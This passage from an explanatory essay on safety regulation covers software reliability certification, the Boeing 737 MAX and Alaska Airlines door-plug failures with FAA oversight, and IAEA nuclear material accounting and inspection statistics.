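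Pilot error is even harder to include in the calculation. A company may rely on the crew to notice a failure and deal with it, but the FAA does not think it feasible to calculate how often crews will get this wrong. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew responds correctly, in effect with a probability of one.

### Software

Software does not wear out, so a programming fault is present from the first day. It has no effect until certain inputs trigger it, and then every copy of the program can fail at the same time. Carrying three computers therefore protects an aircraft against a broken circuit but not against a mistake in the program that all three run.

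*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines whether any kind of testing could show that software is as reliable as aircraft need it to be. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly limit. A single copy of a program that just met this target would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

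One possible shortcut is to measure how fast a program improves as programmers remove its faults, and to extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault would cause failures less often than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

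Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independently, two would fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli accept that separate versions may help, but object that nobody could measure how much. Two versions might fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than the calculation implies, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

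The argument has exceptions. The flight-control programs that Butler and Finelli considered handle ten or more inputs a second. A program that handled one input a day could reach the target in about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A general standard is therefore unlikely to require such numbers, and Ashmore warns that companies that only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk as a result. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". None of these points makes it practical to show that an airliner's flight-control software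 meets the target.

The FAA deals with the problem by examining how the company writes and checks the software. It accepts an industry standard, DO-178C, which sets five levels according to the worst outcome a software fault could cause.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition shown to change the decision it belongs to |
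| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Each statement run at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No set amount |

The objectives include writing down what the software must do, tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, testing the code against the requirements and controlling later changes. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do more of the checking.

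To illustrate the last column, suppose a warning sounds if the flaps are up and the engines are at high power, or if someone presses a test button. Level C needs only one test, which runs the code that sounds the warning. Level B also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A needs at least four tests, which together show that the flaps, the engine power and the button can each change whether the warning sounds. Testing every combination would take eight tests, which is easy with three conditions, but the number doubles with each condition added.

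DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level, so level A software has not been shown to fail less than once in a billion hours. The case for the standard is reasonable, but it rests on the argument that careful development removes faults and on a good record in service, not on a measured failure rate. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot settle which development method is best at such low failure rates, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or other kinds of reasoning. A more important limit for what follows is that DO-178C checks whether software does what its requirements specify, and software can pass that check even when the requirements are bad.

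### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply up, the engine casings produced extra lift and the controls felt lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

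MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, the software pushed the nose down even when the angle was safe. The pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but the software could push the nose down again about five seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". Under the limits in the table, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft could have had 30 such activations a year and still met the standard. If Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design that depended on one sensor.

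The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within seconds. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the broken sensor that would cause the movement. On a real flight the broken sensor would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings at the same time. A House of Representatives committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

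The software also changed late in the project. Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 by amending a type certificate it had issued in 1967.

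In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. Boeing's assumption that pilots could handle the fault therefore had some basis, but it was far too confident. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Its crew had also switched off the motor, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

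### What the FAA had delegated

For decades the FAA has let selected private individuals make findings on its behalf. Its type certification manual allows authorised designees to carry out any FAA duty described there, unless the manual specifies otherwise. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had a unit of roughly 1,500 employees with this kind of authority, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it. The FAA delegated approval of the safety assessment covering MCAS to that unit.

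Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer employs the people who know the aircraft best, and the FAA could not hire enough specialists to repeat all their work. But the employees who make findings for the FAA also work for a company with a delivery schedule. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee later published, 39% of respondents from the unit said they had experienced undue pressure.

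Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who exercise delegated authority, and it forbids companies from pressuring them improperly. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the findings on that feature.

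The Act left delegation in place, but it also changed the guidance on section 25.1309. Since 2024 the FAA has put more emphasis on documenting possible failures and the time pilots need to respond to them. Companies that rely on the crew should verify that pilots will recognise the warning and have time to act. If pilots might not, the company should examine what would happen and change the system. This addresses the mistake behind MCAS fairly directly. It still depends on experts judging how a frightened crew will behave, although the FAA notes that complicated cases may need simulator or flight tests.

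### The courts

The criminal case against Boeing was about deceiving the regulator, not causing the crashes. In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training airline crews needed. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charge, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee charged.

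In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. That November the judge dismissed the case at the department's request, although he disagreed with its decision. The Spanish blogger Wicho reported this in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025) and thought that Boeing had probably escaped a trial for good.

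Most of the families settled their civil claims privately. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* describes one case that reached a verdict, in which the jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight. If the families of all 346 victims had received that much, the total would have been about $10 billion. Boeing could have paid that, and it lost considerably more from the grounding of the fleet. It was therefore not judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, at least for accidents of this size, but the prospect of such losses did not stop it from making the mistake.

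### A bad system or a system badly run?

Many people in aviation see the 737 MAX as a failure to apply good rules. On this view, the method for preventing the accidents already existed, and a company that rated the failure correctly could not have let it depend on one sensor. The remedy supports this view because it was fairly simple. The new software compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull. After examining the problem properly, the FAA required those changes and new pilot training, and it let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. Better staffing, stronger protection for Boeing's engineers and an up-to-date safety assessment might have led to the same design before the accidents.

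The opposing view is that the mistakes came from features that any system of design approval will have. The regulator knows less than the company, so it has to rely on the company's account of what could go wrong. Somebody has to judge how severe a failure would be before calculating how rare it must be, and the later arithmetic may not reveal an error in that judgement. Modern aircraft are too complicated for officials to check everything, so some delegation is hard to avoid. Approval can also make others less careful. Airlines and foreign authorities had largely accepted the FAA's certificate, and few examined MCAS for themselves.

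Both views have merit, but the first explains this case better. The FAA did not need to know more about flight controls than Boeing did to ask what would happen if the sensor failed, and it could have requested a realistic simulation. The second view is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof of safety, and to have someone outside the company check the severity ratings and the assumptions about pilots.

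The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a weak argument for giving up design approval, because they do not show that anything else would have worked better. Boeing already faced lawsuits and enormous commercial losses if the aircraft crashed. No one can count the dangerous designs that companies changed or abandoned because they expected the FAA to reject them. The months between the two crashes also give some idea of the risk of waiting for accidents to reveal a problem. After the first crash, the FAA left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came before the fix was ready.

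## Supervising how aircraft are built, maintained and flown

A sound design protects passengers only if the factory follows it and the airline keeps the aircraft in the same condition for the 20 or 30 years it flies. So after the FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate, it separately approves the factory, each finished aircraft, the airline's maintenance and the people who do the work.

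### From the factory to the hangar

A manufacturer that builds aircraft in volume needs a production certificate. The FAA grants it based on the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for controlling drawings, checking suppliers, inspecting work and dealing with parts that don't match the design. FAA inspectors then audit the system and examine samples of its output rather than every part of every aircraft.

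Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA can issue the certificate itself or let the manufacturer's authorised staff do so. It usually has no expiry date, but it is valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

An airline must follow an FAA-approved maintenance programme that sets out what to inspect or replace and how often. For the most critical jobs, mechanics may not inspect their own work. The airline can send aircraft to an outside repair station that the FAA has certified for that kind of work, but the airline remains responsible for the result. To qualify, mechanics must attend an approved school or gain at least 18 months of experience, or 30 months to work on both airframes and engines, and then pass written, oral and practical tests.

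A licence shows that a mechanic knows how to fit a bolt, but not that the mechanic fitted a particular one. The evidence for that is the signed record of each job, and inspectors spend much of their time reading these records.

### Airworthiness directives

Some faults appear only after an aircraft has entered service. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect, repair or change the aircraft by a deadline. Nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply.

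One directive concerned the oxygen supply on Boeing 737s. Small chemical generators above the seats feed the passengers' masks, and straps hold the generators in place over adhesive pads. In 2023 an airline told Boeing that generators had slipped out of position on two of its aircraft. Boeing found that the adhesive was failing and stopped using those pads on new aircraft in December. It sent airlines draft repair instructions in April 2024 and final ones in June. In July the FAA made the work compulsory through directive 2024-13-02. Owners of existing aircraft therefore had no legal duty to act until seven months after Boeing changed its production line.

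The FAA usually proposes a directive and invites comments before issuing it, but it can move much faster when it thinks the danger is immediate. It issues new directives all the time. ABC7 Chicago's *Seats on hundreds of Boeing 737 MAX jets may need inspections* (2026) covers an FAA warning in July 2026 that workers might have installed seats incorrectly, an error that no review of drawings could have found. The following month, the agency ordered checks for cracks around the doors, as Jain reported in *FAA orders inspections of more than 470 Boeing 737 Max jets* (2026).

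### Safety management systems

A directive depends on somebody having noticed a fault. A safety management system is supposed to make a company look for hazards before they cause trouble. It is a form of management-based regulation, and the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) requires it to have four parts:

- A safety policy, under which senior managers accept responsibility.
- Risk management, in which the company identifies hazards, judges how serious they are and decides what to do.
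- Safety assurance, which checks whether those measures work.
- Safety promotion, meaning training and communication.

The FAA gives the example of a miscalibrated factory tool. Pilots notice small, repeated problems with the controls and tell their airline, which tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the problem to the tool, corrects it and works out which other aircraft need checking. Without a system for passing on such reports, each pilot might treat the problem as a minor nuisance.

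The FAA adopted this requirement for airlines in 2015 and extended it in 2024 to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours and the main aircraft manufacturers. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers in the 2020 Act that followed the 737 MAX crashes. AIN (2024) gives the numbers as 65 companies with design or production certificates, 1,848 charter and commuter operators and 694 air tour operators. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to put their systems in place, including a confidential way for employees to report hazards.

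The evidence for the rule is fairly thin. The FAA estimated that it would cost $47.4 million a year but did not quantify the benefits, and it described the support from companies in its voluntary programme as "anecdotal evidence". It also reviewed 215 accidents among charter and commuter operators from 2015 to 2019 and identified 35, about one in six, that involved deaths or serious injuries and that a safety management system could have mitigated. That count may be too high, because reviewers who already know what went wrong can easily imagine a system that would have caught it.

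Inspectors can verify much of this by reading the policy, following a hazard report through to a decision, or asking a mechanic how to raise a concern. But they cannot verify that the company has found all its important hazards, because there is no record of a hazard that nobody noticed. Few reports might mean that there are few problems, or that employees are afraid to report them.

Boeing voluntarily set up a safety management system under a 2015 settlement with the FAA, and it began operating in June 2021. The FAA accepted the system because Boeing had created the necessary processes, but did not inspect how well they worked. Most of the inspectors interviewed later had not yet been trained in such systems. When accident investigators interviewed workers on the 737 production line, none could describe what a safety management system was.

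### The Alaska Airlines door plug

Those interviews followed an accident on January 5, 2024. An Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing from Portland, Oregon, when a door plug measuring about 29 by 59 inches blew out of its side. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an extra exit that planes with fewer seats don't need. The pilots returned safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

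The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. Its *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the cause to three days in Boeing's factory at Renton, Washington. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with the plug properly bolted. Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug, and on September 18, 2023, somebody opened it so that the supplier's workers could replace them. The only member of the door team who had opened one before was on leave. The next evening, when no one from the door team was on duty, somebody closed the plug without refitting the four bolts that stopped it from sliding upwards. By September 20 workers could cover the area with insulation.

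Boeing's procedures required a removal record whenever workers disturbed an installation that had already passed inspection. For the plug, the record would have listed the bolts to refit and required a new inspection. Nobody created one, so the quality inspector checked the paperwork for the rivets and had no reason to look at the plug. Investigators never learned who had opened or closed it.

Any one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public's (2025) account of the board's findings. Without them, the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over about three months of flights. The outside gap grew by at most half an inch, too little for a pilot to notice during a normal walk around the aircraft.

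The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight more than the unidentified workers. Boeing's instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions to creating a record than reasons for creating one. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years. It had also been trying to raise production since 2022, and had hired people with no manufacturing experience without assessing how this would affect quality.

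The NTSB also criticised the FAA. Between October 2022 and September 2023, its inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 possible violations, none of which involved the instructions for removing parts. Yet the agency had dealt with 16 compliance problems involving those instructions since 2018. The FAA had assigned five inspectors to 737 production.

More official inspection of finished aircraft might not have helped. Boeing lost the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and regained none of it until 2025 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The FAA must therefore have certified the Alaska aircraft itself, even though the bolts were missing behind the wall panels.

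### What changed afterwards

The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected the plugs. By mid-February airlines had checked all but two, and every inspected aircraft had its bolts. The agency then limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls this restriction unprecedented.

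| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The FAA stops Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production beyond 38 a month |
| September 2025 | Boeing may issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | The FAA raises the limit to 42 a month |
| May 2026 | The FAA supports an increase to 47 a month |
| July 2026 | Boeing may again issue certificates for every 737 MAX and 787 |

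Boeing has taken time to use the latest increase. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that slow wing production delayed Boeing in reaching a steady rate of 47 aircraft a month. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that the company next aims to build 52 a month in 2027.

The production limit was sensible because it addressed the pressure to build faster with inexperienced staff. It probably also hurt Boeing more than a fine would have, since the company had far more orders than it could fill. But a lower production rate does not by itself ensure that workers refit bolts, so the FAA also sent more inspectors to the factories and required a plan to improve quality. Boeing simplified its instructions, restricted who could start a removal, and made new members of the door team perform each task ten times under supervision.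 It also stopped moving unfinished aircraft along the line unless they had met set milestones or someone had assessed the risk.

Over eight months in which Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, the FAA found similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and it gave this as a reason for restoring Boeing's authority. The result suggests that Boeing's staff were no more lenient than the FAA's, although they knew that the FAA was watching. It is weaker evidence about hidden defects, which either group could miss.

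A design change may be the more dependable remedy. Boeing and Spirit developed extra catches that would hold the plug even without its bolts and would prevent workers from fitting the wall panels until the catches were engaged. Cords would also keep any removed bolts hanging in view. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the FAA was unlikely to certify the change before 2026. The NTSB wants the FAA to follow certification with a directive requiring the new parts on aircraft already in service.

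### Learning from accidents and near misses

The NTSB does not write or enforce aviation rules, so it can criticise the FAA without judging its own work. After its door-plug investigation, it made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing, but neither has to accept them.

In 2011, for example, the NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines to train crews to communicate while wearing oxygen masks. The FAA published advice instead. On the Alaska flight, the pilots took off their masks and then could not hear each other or air traffic control through their headsets, because they had not switched the microphones back. Neither had practised this procedure in a 737 MAX simulator, and three of the airline's instructors did not know that step either. The mistake did not affect the landing. This time the NTSB asked the FAA only to encourage airlines to provide the training.

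Investigators in other countries often never publish a report. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that countries had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as an international treaty requires. The figure was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa.

Serious accidents are now so rare that regulators also need to learn from near misses, which people may hide if they expect punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

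The FAA makes a similar bargain with companies, forgoing enforcement if a manufacturer promptly discloses a violation and corrects it. Boeing made nine such disclosures about its instructions for removing parts between 2018 and 2023, and its employees filed 35 internal reports about the same instructions between January 2019 and April 2024. The people responsible therefore had plenty of information. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions, but the problem kept coming back. The FAA normally destroyed enforcement records five years after a case closed, which made a ten-year pattern harder to see.

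Protected reporting still seems worth having, because punishing every disclosure would probably have led to fewer disclosures. But leniency is easier to justify for the first report than for the ninth, and a regulator needs to check that the promised repair has worked.

### How much of the safety record regulation explains

The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that the risk of death from flying fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

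Progress has been slower more recently. IATA counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so the rate fell by a little over a third. In 2025, eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights killed 394 people on board, more than three-quarters of them in two crashes. Fatal accidents average only about six a year, so chance alone could shift a five-year rate by roughly a third.

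The rate for all accidents, including those without deaths, has barely moved. IATA (2026) reports a ten-year average of 1.31 per million flights, against 1.27 for the latest five years. This may be partly because IATA counts damage above $1 million as an accident and has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since 2005.

Regulation is only one possible cause of the long improvement in aviation safety. Jet engines became more reliable, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Airlines also have commercial reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft and frighten customers. These causes are hard to separate because regulators often spread what companies invented. For example, an engineer at a private firm developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and the FAA made it compulsory on large airliners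 after the TWA crash.

In 2021–2025, airlines based in Africa had 9.37 accidents per million flights, about 50 times the rate in North Asia, which includes China. African airlines use turboprops for more of their flights, and turboprops have a higher accident rate than jets worldwide, though not in every region. But African airlines' jets also had more than five times the global jet accident rate, although that figure rests on about three accidents a year. Most airliners come from a few manufacturers whose designs have been through similar approvals, so design approval cannot explain much of the gap between regions. Maintenance, training and official supervision could explain some of it, as could poor runways and a lack of money.

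Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest. The audit may make airlines safer, but well-run airlines are also more likely to seek it and pass. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that supervision, public or private, improves safety.

Private flying in the United States has lighter rules and a much worse record, at roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. If an average airline flight lasts about two hours, the airlines' rate is around 100 times lower. But private pilots often fly alone, in small aircraft with one engine, and many have little experience of bad weather. They are also regulated, since they need licences and most of their aircraft have type certificates and must comply with directives. Helland and Tabarrok's study of small aircraft suggests that owners' choices, such as flying less at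 night, also measurably affect safety.

Regulation probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, because several of its requirements directly address known causes of crashes. Nobody has the comparison needed to measure that share, since no country lets large airlines operate without these rules.

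## Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Aviation regulators have learned a great deal from crashes. Governments could not risk learning about nuclear weapons the same way, so they needed to find a stage well before an explosion at which they could impose controls. In January 1946 a US State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to identify one.

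### The case against relying on promises and inspectors

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the idea they had started from, which was popular at the time: outlawing atomic weapons by treaty and sending inspectors to catch anyone who cheated. The report is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

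Their main objection was that peaceful and military nuclear work involve many of the same steps. If every country may do that work and promises to stop short of a bomb, its neighbours have only its word to rely on. An atomic bomb is also well suited to a surprise attack, so a country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

The consultants doubted that inspectors could remove this suspicion. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the instruments and question staff of every rank. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a technique they had never heard of. But people with that knowledge would rarely want a career in policing and auditing, and their questions would imply that the host country was lying.

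*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed ending each country's legal right to carry out the dangerous activities. An international authority would control uranium mining, run the plants that produced bomb material and do any research on nuclear explosives. Countries could still do other research and run the safer kinds of reactor, under licences and inspection. The ban would make inspection much simpler, because a national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose.

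The Soviet Union blocked a version of the plan at the United Nations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is much closer to the arrangement the consultants rejected. Countries keep their own plants and their right to peaceful nuclear energy. All members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to make nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. Suppliers also restrict exports of enrichment equipment.

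The consultants seem to have overestimated how many countries would build the bomb. Eighty years later, nine countries have it, though many more have the industry to make one. Inspection may be only part of the reason, since military alliances and the cost of a weapons programme have also discouraged countries from building one.

### Why the alarm has to come before the weapon

Safeguards have to detect an effort to build a bomb before the country finishes it, because the country can hide a finished bomb or threaten to use it against anyone who tries to take it away. How early they have to detect the effort depends on the material.

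Uranium matters mainly because of one isotope, uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of the natural metal. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched under the rules from 20% upwards. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives a significant quantity for each material and estimates how long a country would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. The last column below shows how quickly the agency aimed to detect a sudden removal, according to the glossary's 2001 edition.

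| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days for metal, 1 to 3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | The same amounts | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

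For uranium, these quantities refer to the uranium-235 alone. Nearly 1.9 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 4% contains 75 kg of it, whereas 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 25 kg. The figures also allow for material lost during manufacturing, so they are not the minimum amounts that can explode.

The conversion times are cautious because they assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even so, under these goals a country with plutonium metal could in principle finish the components within ten days of an inspection, when the next inspection might still be three weeks away. The agency now plans its work around the routes by which each country could obtain material, and it may accept longer detection times where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

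### From declaration to conclusion

Under IAEA safeguards, a country declares what nuclear material it holds and describes any new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors later compare the finished building with the plans, because someone could remove material unnoticed through a pipe or doorway that the plans don't show.

The plant's operator then does most of the measuring. It divides the site into areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and periodically takes an inventory. The national authority sends these accounts to the agency. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material that inspectors have already checked.

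Inspectors compare the operator's records with the country's reports, and then compare both with the material. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Some inspections are unannounced.

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose containers at random. The number they need is approximately

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of containers that a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. Someone who wants 8 kg must empty four of them. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors need to check 88. For a 20% chance, which the agency uses where it needs less assurance, they need only 11.

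A more careful thief could take 40 grams from every can. Each of the 200 cans would then be short by only 2%, which an inspector with a simple radiation detector might not notice. The agency therefore uses quick checks on many containers and precise measurements on a few.

Finally, analysts in Vienna test whether measurement error can explain any discrepancies, and they follow up on those it cannot explain. The agency publishes its conclusions about each country's compliance once a year. It describes these conclusions as credible assurance and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

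### Countable items and loose material

At most reactors, accounting is fairly simple. The fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them, identify them and confirm that none are dummies. If the records list 150 assemblies and the inspector counts 149, either one is missing or there is a mistake in the count or the records.

Plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or separate plutonium handle gas, liquid or powder, which the agency calls bulk material. Nobody can count it, and every measurement is slightly off. Some of it also sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate how much there is. At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for:

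material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

For countable items, the recorded amount minus the measured amount should be zero. For bulk material it almost never is, and it may be negative, meaning that the plant measured more material than it had recorded.

Imagine a large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel and has the following accounts for one year.

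| Entry | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 kg |
| Receipts | 8,000 kg |
| Shipments | 7,900 kg |
| Closing stock | 470 kg |
| Unaccounted for | 30 kg |

The missing 30 kg is nearly four significant quantities, but it may be only measurement error. The IAEA expects the balance at such a plant to have a standard deviation of about 1%. If that applies to the 8,000 kg passing through, the standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An operator who had diverted nothing would often record a gap of 30 kg or more.

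The agency could investigate whenever the gap exceeded about 132 kg, which would give a plant with no missing material a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. If somebody removed 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only to 6%. It would reach 90% only if they removed about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities.

The 1% error figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But even if the plant cut its error to 0.1%, it would have only about a 26% chance of noticing 8 kg missing over a year. Repeating a measurement averages out random errors but doesn't correct a scale that always reads slightly high.

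Calculating the material balance more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the plant did this monthly and kept the error to 1% of each month's throughput, an 8 kg loss in one month would have about a one-in-three chance of triggering an alarm. That is optimistic, because the operator would have to estimate the material inside running equipment. Checking more often also produces more false alarms, and somebody who took less than a kilogram a month would still be hard to catch.

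Scale causes most of the difficulty. With a 1% error, a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year has an uncertainty of one significant quantity. A uranium enrichment plant could handle 37,500 kg of uranium-235 a year before its uncertainty reached one significant quantity, because the agency expects an error of only 0.2% at such plants and the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is larger.

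### How seals and cameras fill the gap

A loss of 8 kg of plutonium can fall within the measurement error, but someone would still have to take the material out of the building. The IAEA therefore combines accounting with containment (walls, containers and other physical barriers) and surveillance (watching those barriers).

Some seals are simple devices with unique markings that show whether anyone has opened a container. Others have a battery and a loop of optical fibre, and log the time of every opening. Cameras record activity in storage areas, and radiation detectors at doorways can register material passing through. If a country agrees, the equipment sends encrypted data straight to the agency, which can notice a failure before the next visit.

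These measures can also save a great deal of work, because inspectors who have already measured a container's contents do not need to measure them again if the seal is intact. At the imaginary plant, monitors on every exit could make removing 8 kg much riskier than accounting alone would.

It is hard to say how much riskier cameras and seals make theft. The agency can calculate the chance that its accounting checks will reveal a given loss, but it has no similar formula for how a camera affects someone deciding whether to steal. A broken seal does not prove theft, since workers break seals by accident and in emergencies. The agency settles such cases by measuring the material again, but for loose plutonium the new measurement brings back the original measurement uncertainty. Where remeasurement is difficult, the agency normally installs two separate containment or surveillance measures so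 that it can still track the material if one fails.

### Material that a country never declared

Accurate accounts of declared material are of little use if a country has a secret plant elsewhere. Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared sites. It then discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries that had agreed to safeguards on all their nuclear material.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it provide more information, including about uranium mines and nuclear research, and give inspectors wider access. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with clean cloths and have laboratories analyse the particles they collect, which are a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The mixture of isotopes in a single particle can show that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the level its owner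 declared.

This weakens one of the objections from 1946, because inspectors can now detect some activities without understanding every machine in the building. They still need to know where to look and to be allowed in.

### Stricter rules for more dangerous material

The IAEA's accounting rules use a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. Treating all uranium alike would either burden ordinary fuel suppliers with excessive precautions or leave the most dangerous material poorly guarded. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. So 100 kg at 4% counts as 0.16 effective kilograms, while the same weight at 60% counts as 36, or 225 times as much. A site that normally uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a nuclear facility and has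 fuller reporting duties.

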